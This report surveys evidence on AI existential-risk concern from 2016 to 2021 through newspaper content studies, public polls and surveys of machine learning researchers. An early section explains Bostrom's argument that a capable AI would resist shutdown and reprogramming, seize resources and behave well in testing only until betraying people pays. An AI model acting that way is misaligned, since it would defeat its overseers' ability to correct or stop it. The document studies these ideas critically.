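# Concern about AI existential risk among elite and specialist audiences, 2016–2021

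## The worry about AI and human extinction, and where it stood in 2016

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. The idea is decades old, but it became a regular subject of general news only in 2014 and 2015, when a best-selling book, several famous scientists and a large donation from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought it to the attention of readers who knew it mostly from films. It is less clear what happened to this concern from 2016 to 2021. It may have faded once the headlines passed, or it may have continued among researchers, donors and officials with little public attention.

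*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the term its usual definition, a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

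### The argument in steps

Most people who think AI poses an existential risk rely on some version of the argument that machines may come to exceed human abilities, that they may pursue goals that differ from ours, and that by then nobody may be able to correct them.

The first step in the argument is that machines could surpass human ability. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article of May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists pointed out that no physical law rules out arrangements of matter that compute better than a human brain. They also repeated an idea that the mathematician Irving Good published in 1965, that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design in a runaway process known as an "intelligence explosion". In *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy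 us all*, Matthews (2014) told readers of the news site Vox that such machines might cure diseases and free people from work. The argument does not strictly require an intelligence explosion. If machines overtook people slowly, the outcome would be the same unless people got the machines' goals right along the way, but a fast overtaking would remove the time for trial and error.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. This is the step in the argument that newcomers tend to resist, because it seems that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity should also see that some aims are stupid. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could have a great deal of that skill and use it to count the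 grains of sand on a Philippine island, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He argued that even if there are objective moral truths, and even if fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

The thesis is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will actually build. Bostrom partly addressed this by also claiming that simple goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. He gave little support for that claim, though much of the argument depends on it.

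*Alignment* is researchers' term for getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. In November 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave a more technical reason to expect trouble with it. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because any gain on the measured variables, however tiny, justifies any sacrifice on the unmeasured ones. For example, a routing program that counts only travel time gives no weight to noise or pedestrian safety. If people care about one of the neglected variables, they may hate the result even though the system achieved the objective they gave it.

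Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, offers a reason why it may not be possible to simply switch a faulty machine off and try again. It holds that very different final goals give a capable system reasons to seek many of the same intermediate things. A system with a goal that lies in the future is more likely to achieve it if the system still exists and still has that goal, so it has reason to avoid shutdown and resist reprogramming. More intelligence, better technology and more raw materials also help with nearly any goal. Giving the system a modest goal doesn't guarantee safety. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could, if nothing better competed for its effort, keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32.

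On this account, people might get in a machine's way, and they are also made of matter it could use. Good behaviour during testing would be only weak evidence that a machine is safe. A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi may cooperate as long as cooperation yields the most digits, and stop when it expects to compute more in a world without humans.

Bostrom qualified the argument in ways that popular versions usually left out. He noted that an agent sometimes has reason to change its final goals, for instance to make a promise believable to others. He also admitted that nobody fully understood how the presence of similarly powerful rivals complicates the reasoning. A sceptic can also question an earlier assumption, that advanced AI will be an agent with a stable, far-reaching goal. Without that assumption, the last step of the argument is much weaker.

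### The publicity of 2014 and 2015

British newspapers had mentioned the subject before 2016. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a press archive for articles containing both terms and found the first in 2007. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was launched at Cambridge in 2012. Some tabloids called it a centre for Terminator studies, but Nerlich credits the launch with making the phrase "existential risk" familiar to the media.

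The article by Hawking and his colleagues appeared in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014 and took the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* as its starting point. His co-authors were Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They compared AI to a superior alien civilisation that had announced it would arrive in a few decades, and complained that humanity was in effect replying that it would leave the lights on. They wrote that little serious research was under way outside four small non-profit institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one of these, the Cambridge centre (Moss, 2014), so the warning, though no doubt sincere, came from within an existing network.

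Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September, according to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*. Although it is a dense work of analytic philosophy, it became a *New York Times* best-seller. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, judged that its contribution was to bring rigour to a messy body of older ideas. He also reported that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit took it seriously, that Bill Gates recommended it, and that Musk promoted it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". By the end of the year, Hawking had told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark reprinted in Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016).

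Some people in technology thought all this was nonsense. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* that the fear was a religious idea expressed in technical terms. He asked readers to imagine cheap, home-printed drones killing people at random. He said the danger lay in the drones, whether teenagers or an algorithm had sent them, and that talk of autonomous AI distracted from the political job of controlling such devices. This is a fair point about drones, but it applies less to Bostrom's case, in which a system's skill at planning lets it find a means of acting that nobody thought to control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that had worked on the problem for years, responded to the online discussion that followed Lanier's essay. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014),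 MIRI complained that several participants had fallen for common misconceptions and probably had not yet read Bostrom's book.

The next burst of news came in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run organisation with Tegmark as its president, gathered researchers in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January, according to a chronology by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. It then issued an open letter. A CSER notice, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), put the early signatories at over 70. By the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter under its title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it had close to 7,000. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) lists the BBC, CNBC and *The Telegraph* among the outlets that covered it.

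The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), praises the potential of AI, refers to "potential pitfalls" and recommends research to make systems robust and beneficial. It doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, so somebody who dismissed Bostrom's scenario could comfortably sign it, and at least one person did. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is on the list of prominent signatories, and Khatchadourian quotes him calling the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". The letter is good evidence that leading researchers accepted safety as a respectable topic, but it is almost useless as a count of people worried about human extinction.

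Musk took the letter as agreement with his own view and on 15 January promised the institute $10 million for research. *The Christian Science Monitor* reported the pledge in January 2015 under the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applicants. Part of the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Only one of the projects that Kumar described as examples concerned superintelligent systems. Others dealt with weapons, economic effects and machines that can explain their decisions.

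### The position at the end of 2016

By 2016 the subject had become more respectable than it was three years earlier. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on an investor's blog, Peter (2016) recalled that in mid-2014 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky could complain, with some plausibility, that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on the problem. In 2016 Peter had trouble telling a MIRI talk from one by a speaker with mainstream credentials. He attributed the change to *Superintelligence*, which looked academic and neutral enough for people to cite without embarrassment. He may have been biased, since he had just given money to MIRI, and his evidence is one conference and some donation figures. The donation figures partly support him, because they show new money reaching several organisations, continuing the growth in spending from the Musk grants.

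By 2016 the worry had become respectable, but many AI researchers did not share it. Khatchadourian found that the people who dismissed the danger tended to work in AI themselves, and many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. The field of AI safety, meaning the people and organisations working explicitly to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, therefore entered the period with influential supporters but many sceptics in the discipline it hoped to change.

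### Attention, concern and audience

"Were people worried about AI?" combines several questions. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much public attention it gets, while *concern* is what people express when asked. Someone who hasn't thought about dangerous AI in years may still sincerely tell a pollster that it is a serious threat. Press coverage is closer to a measure of salience, but it reflects what editors chose to print, and the headlines of January 2015 don't show how many people were still thinking about AI in March.

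An *elite audience* here means people with unusual influence over ideas, money or policy, such as researchers, officials, funders, editors and readers of serious non-fiction. A *niche audience* is a small public that follows a subject closely through its own outlets, and its members may have no influence at all. *The New Yorker* reached an elite audience, while internet forums where people had argued about superintelligence for years served a niche one. Some audiences fit neither category, such as the readers of the popular blog Wait But Why (2015), which published a long two-part essay on superintelligence in January 2015, written in plain language with jokes. A search of newspaper archives would miss these readers.

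The *effective altruism* movement, a niche audience that matters more than its size suggests, uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and directs money and careers to them. Many of its members came to care about existential risk through the view now called *longtermism*, that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would save 7.4 million lives on average, and vastly more if future generations are counted. Critics of this reasoning usually question whether anyone can actually reduce the risk by that much. Still, it explains why a small group would go on funding work on an unlikely-sounding danger after reporters had lost interest in it.

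### Three hypotheses

Concern about AI and extinction may have changed in any of three ways after 2015, each of which would leave different evidence. It may have *receded*, falling in every audience. It may have *migrated*, losing the attention of the general public while holding or gaining ground in smaller circles. Or it may have *grown from a narrow base*, with the smaller circles expanding and the general public never having paid it much attention, even in 2015.

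| Evidence | Concern receded | Concern migrated | Concern grew from a narrow base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press counts | Coverage drops after 2015 in general and specialist outlets alike | Coverage drops in mass-market outlets and holds or rises in serious and specialist ones | Mass-market coverage is thin throughout, with at most a brief bump in 2014–2015 |
| Polls | Fewer people raise the danger unprompted, and fewer express worry when asked | Fewer people raise it unprompted; worry when asked may stay level | Hardly anyone raises it unprompted at any date |
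| Expert surveys | Researchers give lower odds of catastrophe and less priority to safety work | Odds and priority hold or rise | Odds and priority hold or rise |
| Grants | Funding shrinks once the first awards run out | Funding holds or grows | Funding holds or grows |
| Policy texts | Mentions of extinction or loss of control dwindle | Mentions persist or spread | Mentions persist or spread |

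The last three rows can count against the view that concern receded, but choosing between the other two views requires evidence about the general public, including a baseline from around 2015. A 2018 poll that found little interest in the subject would be consistent with both.

Several of these measures can also mislead. If newspapers print more stories about AI of every kind, mentions of extinction could rise in number while shrinking as a share of the coverage. A second open letter, in the summer of 2015, called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and a careless search will count mentions of that separate cause as fear of superintelligence. Most polls name the worry in the question, so they measure concern but not whether people would raise the issue unprompted. Grants lag behind opinion. The Musk-backed awards were to run for up to three years from September 2015, so a laboratory could be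 spending money in 2018 because of enthusiasm in 2015. An official who mentions the risk in a government report may do so only to dismiss it.

Concern could also have changed in different directions across audiences. If donors grew more worried while AI researchers grew less worried, the result would not fit neatly into any of the three columns.

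## What newspaper counts and opinion polls show about the wider public

From 2016 to 2021, few members of the public seem to have thought much about AI causing human extinction, though many would express some worry if a pollster raised the subject. The common belief that the public paid the issue little attention is therefore probably right. Large American papers printed far more about AI after 2015 than before it, and at least until 2018 they also printed more about AI as a threat, so there is much weaker support for the related belief that newspapers lost interest after the publicity of 2014–2015.

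Press studies are an imperfect guide to the general public because most rely on a few prestigious newspapers. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) criticizes several of the most comprehensive studies for relying heavily on *The New York Times* when most people get their news from free websites. The counts mostly show what an educated American reader could have come across, so polls are better evidence about everyone else.

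### How little there was to begin with

The longest record of press coverage comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Fast and Horvitz collected every article that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all. They extracted just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph and marked which hopes and fears about AI it expressed. One of the fears was loss of control, which the researchers illustrated with Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

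Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Some of these were probably mistakes, because a paragraph counted if just one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, the military use of AI, about one paragraph in five did not belong. The category was also much broader than extinction. One of their examples, from 2009, described computer scientists discussing whether to limit research that could weaken human control over machines, including machines that chat with customers on the phone.

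The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control nevertheless more than tripled from the 1980s to the 2010s. "Doomsday" was among the subject keywords most closely tied to AI stories from 2010 to 2015. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period studied. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on their labelled paragraphs, ran it on five years of Reddit posts, and found a similar increase in talk of losing control. Reddit's users were not representative of the public, so this shows at most that the trend extended beyond one newspaper.

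Newspaper articles that used the word "apocalypse" hardly ever concerned AI up to and including 2015, according to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*. They were mostly about the environment, despite the publicity about AI risk in 2014–2015, when Hawking gave his warning and Musk made his donation.

The publicity had more effect on Twitter. The link between AI and risk became prominent there after the last quarter of 2014, and in tweets from 2007 to 2018 that risk was mostly existential. The idea spread because well-known experts talked about it in public, not because of an accident or disaster. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed the same series of warnings from 2014 to 2018 and argued that the eminent scientists and entrepreneurs behind them had questionable knowledge of AI. This criticism applies to some extent to Hawking,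 who was a physicist, but not to Stuart Russell. In either case, the worry depended on a few famous people for its publicity, and readers had no event to remember once those people moved on to other subjects.

### Newspapers after 2015

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) should show whether the subject dropped out of the news after 2015. The researchers searched *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *USA Today* and the *New York Post* for the phrase "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018. They reported 2,485 articles, most of them from *The New York Times*, although their figures for the individual papers total only 2,211. They sampled 399 articles in proportion to each year's and each paper's output, and three graduate students coded these by topic and by the risks and benefits they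 mentioned.

Business was the main topic of about 35% of the sample, compared with 24% for science and technology. Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, or roughly 9%. However, the proportion of articles that at least touched on threats reached a record high in 2018, which suggests the subject had not faded.

The number of articles mentioning threats probably grew even faster than their share of the coverage. The five papers were printing much more about AI, so the sample contains 24 articles from 2015 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018. If the share mentioning threats also rose, the number of such articles grew at least sixfold. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 24 articles from 2015, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for the number to have actually fallen.

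This is not good evidence of growing fear of extinction. Chuan and colleagues did not define "threat", and newspapers may have become more critical of AI in general. The share of articles discussing ethics, a related topic, rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. The students also rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it raised. Articles were fairly specific about misuse, job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings. They were vague about threats to human existence, so readers would have had trouble learning why anyone thought AI might kill them.

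*Contending Frames*, a study from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, tracked four common ways of presenting AI in the news. One of them, "Killer Robots", peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015 and later became the least common of the four. The researchers took this as a sign that early concern about the military use of AI had become less salient. The open letter against autonomous weapons came out in the summer of 2015, so the peak probably owes more to that campaign than to any argument about superintelligence.

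Researchers differ on when overall AI coverage peaked. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, searched *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020 for articles on AI and automation. They sorted 10,089 articles into topics by computer and read 1,039 of them closely. In their data, the excitement was most visible in 2016 and 2017. Stories about work, the largest topic, peaked at 383 in 2016 and then declined, while stories about health kept increasing until 2019. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, added *The Wall Street Journal* and counted only articles with AI as a main subject. They found very little coverage until 2015, a steady increase from about 2016, a peak in 2019 and then a decline until the release of ChatGPT.

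The difference probably comes from the search terms, since "automation" brings in many articles about jobs. More importantly, both peaks came after 2015. Attention to AI in these papers rose to several times its level during the years of Hawking and Musk's warnings before it eventually fell.

Neither team counted extinction stories separately over time. Cools and colleagues came closest with a category they named "Frankenstein monster", for articles that presented the technology as a grave threat to humankind or to what it means to be human. It was especially prominent in articles about work, whose writers feared that machines would take over or eliminate jobs. The number of articles in this category would therefore rise and fall with worries about unemployment, regardless of any change in worries about survival. Over the full 35 years, articles that presented AI as a "helping hand" were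 more common.

The evidence is better for the very end of the period. Vicsek and colleagues examined all 208 articles with AI as a central topic that the three newspapers in their study published between July 2021 and June 2022. Over half mentioned some shortcoming of the technology, about a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, usually when somebody was criticising them as hype. Fear of mass unemployment had almost vanished too, appearing in just five articles. The newspapers had mostly stopped printing dramatic predictions of any kind and were writing about whether products worked.

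By 2021, these three papers, among the most serious in the United States and read by many officials and executives, were giving the subject very little space. This counts against the idea that the worry had moved to the serious press while popular outlets dropped it. If concern was holding up in elite circles, it was mainly through other channels.

No study appears to count press mentions of extinction or superintelligence year by year from 2014 to 2022, though such a count would settle most of this question. The nearest substitute is the yearly share of articles touching on threats in Chuan and colleagues' sample, but it stops in September 2018 and may include much more than extinction.

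Data on internet searches add little. Ryazanov and colleagues plotted Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" from October 2021 to October 2023 and found an enormous jump after ChatGPT came out. But their data cover only the last few months of 2016–2021, and people who search for "AI" could have many reasons unrelated to risk. Data on searches for a phrase like "AI extinction" would be more useful, if there were enough searches to plot.

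Outside the United States, the best-known work is the Reuters Institute's 2018 study of how British media covered AI. Vicsek and colleagues cite it as finding that business interests heavily influenced the coverage, which critics said led the media to play down the risks. Chuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where almost two-thirds of the sampled articles quoted someone from a company and 29% quoted a scientist. Reporters covering a product launch mostly talk to the people launching the product, who have little reason to bring up existential risk.

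Popular outlets are the biggest gap in the record. Ryazanov and colleagues studied 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Daily Mail*, but only for the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, so their earliest evidence is from mid-2022. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles they collected dated from before the release, and coverage at the five Indian sites was minimal. They found the articles through Google's search engine, which may favour recent items, so the true imbalance could be smaller. But it seems that large parts of the mass-market press had barely begun to write about AI, let alone existential risk.

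### What people told pollsters

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked a representative sample of Americans about extinction in 2018. They worked with GovAI, an AI governance research group then at Oxford. The pollster YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and used matching to select a sample of 2,000 that resembled the adult population, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*.

The interviewers first defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the wording of the question that followed. It asked people to suppose that such machines "could be developed one day", and then to say how positive or negative they expected the overall impact "to be on humanity in the long run". They could choose from these answers:

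| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| I don't know | 18% |

Zhang and Dafoe reported in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* that about a third of Americans expected such technology to be harmful, while just over a quarter expected it to be beneficial. The 12% who answered "extremely bad" may include people who did not fear extinction, although the figure is often cited as the share who did. Someone who expected permanent mass poverty, for example, would have had to choose the same answer. The 12% is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the 9% probability that AI researchers on average gave to the same outcome.

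At the start of the interview, the same respondents had not seemed especially worried about AI. Before answering any other questions about it, each of them rated five dangers drawn at random from a list of fifteen, estimating how likely each was to happen within ten years and how much damage it would do on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages are in GovAI's *Appendix C*. Harmful consequences of AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely, at 45%, while natural disasters came first at 69%. For damage, AI scored 2.29, and only a failure to address climate change scored lower.

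The percentages are not worth much, because taken literally they imply that about eight of the fifteen disasters would strike within a decade, each harming at least a tenth of the world's population. The ranking is more believable, and Zhang and Dafoe's GovAI report, *General attitudes toward AI*, suggests two explanations for it. The average American may not have thought of AI as a serious global risk, or people may have worried about advanced AI but expected the trouble to come more than ten years later.

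The second explanation is possible but a little strained. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028, so people who feared it would have to expect it to arrive soon but do its damage slowly. I'm wary of expecting the answers to be that consistent.

Respondents had read a definition of AI, seen examples of its uses and answered a series of questions about it before they reached the question about the long run. Many were probably forming an opinion during the survey.

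### How a question can bring out a worry

Polls that ask about AI risk directly can record worries that respondents would not have raised themselves. Someone in 2018 whose main concerns were the rent and a parent's health might have answered an open question about the future by mentioning money, illness and perhaps the climate. If the pollster had instead asked them to suppose that machines would one day outperform people at nearly everything, they might have remembered a film or a headline about Stephen Hawking and answered that it sounded bad. That answer could be sincere, but the pollster would have supplied the subject, the scenario and even the word "extinction", and the respondent would not have had to give up any other worry to express this one.

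European data from the previous year show how large this effect can be. In a 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, 88% of respondents agreed that robots and AI require careful management, but fewer than half said they had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the past year. Even if everyone who disagreed or had no opinion had also heard nothing about AI, at least 38% of respondents must have agreed without having come across it that year. When Zhang and Dafoe repeated the question in the United States, 82% agreed.

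Poll results depend as much on the form of the question as on its subject. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 British Science Association poll, published under a headline saying that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. A year later, YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 5% chose robots or AI. Most of the worried third are very unlikely to have changed their minds in that time. Someone who considers AI a threat could still use all three choices on nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

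YouGov's question is especially valuable because the company kept asking it. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival*, published by YouGov, reports that the figure was still only 7% in February 2022. The series is the best available evidence on how the public's view changed over the period, and it shows hardly any change. It has no reading from 2014 or early 2015, so it can't rule out an earlier peak. But if the publicity of those years had alarmed a large part of the British public, more than one person in twenty should still have been choosing AI in 2016. The steady, low figures fit better with a concern that never had a wide following than with one that the public picked up and then dropped.

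Even this question prompts people, since AI is on the list. A stricter test would ask them to name possible causes of extinction without a list. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* did roughly this, comparing people's answers before and after they saw a news item about the danger, but it came after the period. A similar series from 2015 onwards would have been far more informative than polls asking whether AI is worrying.

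People who worried about AI in these years often had more ordinary problems in mind than existential risk. Chuan and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 76% of Americans worried that robotics and AI would increase inequality. Many people were also hopeful. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 77% expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found the mix of responses named in their title, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, in proportions that varied by country. People who found AI "worrying" could have been thinking of job loss or loss of privacy, so that response doesn't measure existential concern.

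### The scale of the change after ChatGPT

News coverage after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives an idea of what high salience would have looked like. On the 18 popular news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, the number of articles about AI rose from an average of 132 a month in the six months before the release to 842 a month in the six months after it. The tone changed too. Two people independently read 400 sentences containing language about danger, half from before the release and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase concerned fraud and other specific abuses, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled.

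By 2023, the share of the British public choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction had risen from 7% to 17% in fifteen months, after barely changing in the previous six years. AI was still well behind nuclear war (55%) and climate change (38%).

Questions that invite people to support caution are much less sensitive to such changes. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 86% of whom wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute does its polling to inform AI policy, and few people would reject an off switch. Similarly, 88% of Europeans wanted careful management in 2017, when most had heard nothing about AI in the past year. The questions and populations differ, but large majorities can evidently favor caution whether or not the public is paying attention.

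Attention also does not necessarily lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns built around existential risk had still not produced sustained public mobilisation. They attributed this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty connecting human extinction with their own lives. Both obstacles would have been at least as great in 2018, before ChatGPT made the technology feel close.

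## What surveys of AI researchers and effective altruists show

Concern about catastrophe among AI researchers does not seem to have receded between 2016 and 2022. The typical researcher gave the same odds of an extremely bad outcome in both years, while many more wanted work on safety, and a small, very worried minority seems to have grown. Still, few researchers were preoccupied with extinction. Most gave it a modest probability when asked, and hardly any named it when a different team later let researchers name their own biggest worry.

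### The 2016 survey and its rerun

The best evidence comes from two nearly identical surveys that Katja Grace led for AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded.

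The second survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), went to about 4,271 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. AI Impacts received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. It stopped collecting answers on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out.

Both surveys defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to assume that such machines would one day exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The much-quoted 5% is therefore the median probability respondents gave to the worst outcome, not the share of researchers who expected it.

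| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least even odds | 3% | 9% |
| Respondents wanting society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |
| Respondents calling Russell's problem very important or among the field's most important | 39% | 58% |
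| Respondents thinking it more valuable to work on than other AI problems | 8% | 27% |

Support for safety research grew most clearly. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise this research, compared with how much it already did. The share answering "much more" rose from 14% to 33%, while the share answering "more" was 35% in both years.

Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, so the samples behind these figures are small. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 167 people answered the safety question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. With samples that small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The increase also held up in a larger survey in 2023, when 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted more priority for safety.

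Reports of the 2016 result differ slightly. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that 48% of respondents wanted more safety research, though the rounded percentages in their table add up to 47%. AI Impacts later gave 49%. These differences are too small to affect the comparison with 2022.

A researcher could easily want more safety research without fearing extinction, or even while thinking superintelligence was a fantasy. The question listed research on long-term existential risks as one example of safety work, but the other examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and finding policies that maximise the public benefits of AI.

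The questions about Stuart Russell's argument are better evidence on this point. AI Impacts showed respondents a summary of Russell's 2014 argument about the danger of capable machines with incomplete objectives. The share who called this at least a very important problem rose by about 19 points between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Even so, 40% of respondents in 2022 thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

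Researchers' growing concern does not seem to have come from a belief that high-level machine intelligence was imminent. Their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second.

### How a median can stay still while a minority grows more worried

To find a median, one lines up the answers from lowest to highest and takes the middle one. It doesn't matter how far above the middle the highest answers are. Suppose that nine researchers gave these chances of an extremely bad outcome in two surveys:

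| Invented survey | Answers, lowest to highest (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 | 5% | about 6% |
| Second | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60 | 5% | about 16% |

The median is the same in both surveys because the five lowest answers are identical. But the four highest have all increased, and two people now think that disaster is at least as likely as not.

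The real answers seem to have changed similarly, but less sharply. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reported that the share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least even odds rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Based on the number of responses, that is at most about ten people in 2016 and about fifty in 2022. The mean in 2022 was 14%, compared with the 9% that GovAI had earlier reported for AI researchers. The 2022 respondents disagreed very widely. Their median was 5%, but a quarter put the chance at zero and nearly half put it at 10% or more.

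The surveys don't show how many individuals changed their minds. The field grew so much between them that, although AI Impacts had randomly split the 2021 authors with another survey team, its portion alone was more than twice the size of the whole 2016 pool. Many of the 2022 respondents must have been newcomers, who may have been more worried when they arrived. This hardly matters for judging whether concern receded among researchers, because newcomers made up much of the profession by then. The timing is a bigger problem, because two surveys six years apart can't show whether opinion shifted gradually or mostly in the first half of 2022.

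### The lower figure from 2019

A survey from the middle of the period is of limited help with the timing because it used different wording. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 responses (20%), mostly in September and October 2019. They also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about long-run effects, and the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

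On these figures, concern fell by more than half and then recovered by 2022, but AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own, because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of machine intelligence. They asked most respondents about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 definition required machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task. Such machines would leave people with much less to offer and perhaps much less control, so respondents could reasonably think a bad outcome more likely.

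Zhang and colleagues partly address this. They kept the old definition for the people they re-contacted, and found no significant difference between the two groups in how good they expected the overall outcome to be. But only 84 of the re-contacted people responded, and the test used an average over all five outcomes, which could easily miss a difference in the worst one.

The median may also exaggerate the change. People tend to answer with round numbers, so if about half say 2% or less and the rest say 5% or more, a fairly small shift can move the median from one figure to the other. Averaged over all five outcomes, researchers were slightly more optimistic in 2019 than in 2016, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2019 survey is weak evidence for a temporary dip in concern, though a dip is possible and would be consistent with the publicity of 2014–2015 wearing off.

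### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

About four in five of the researchers contacted for each survey did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, all of these figures could be too high.

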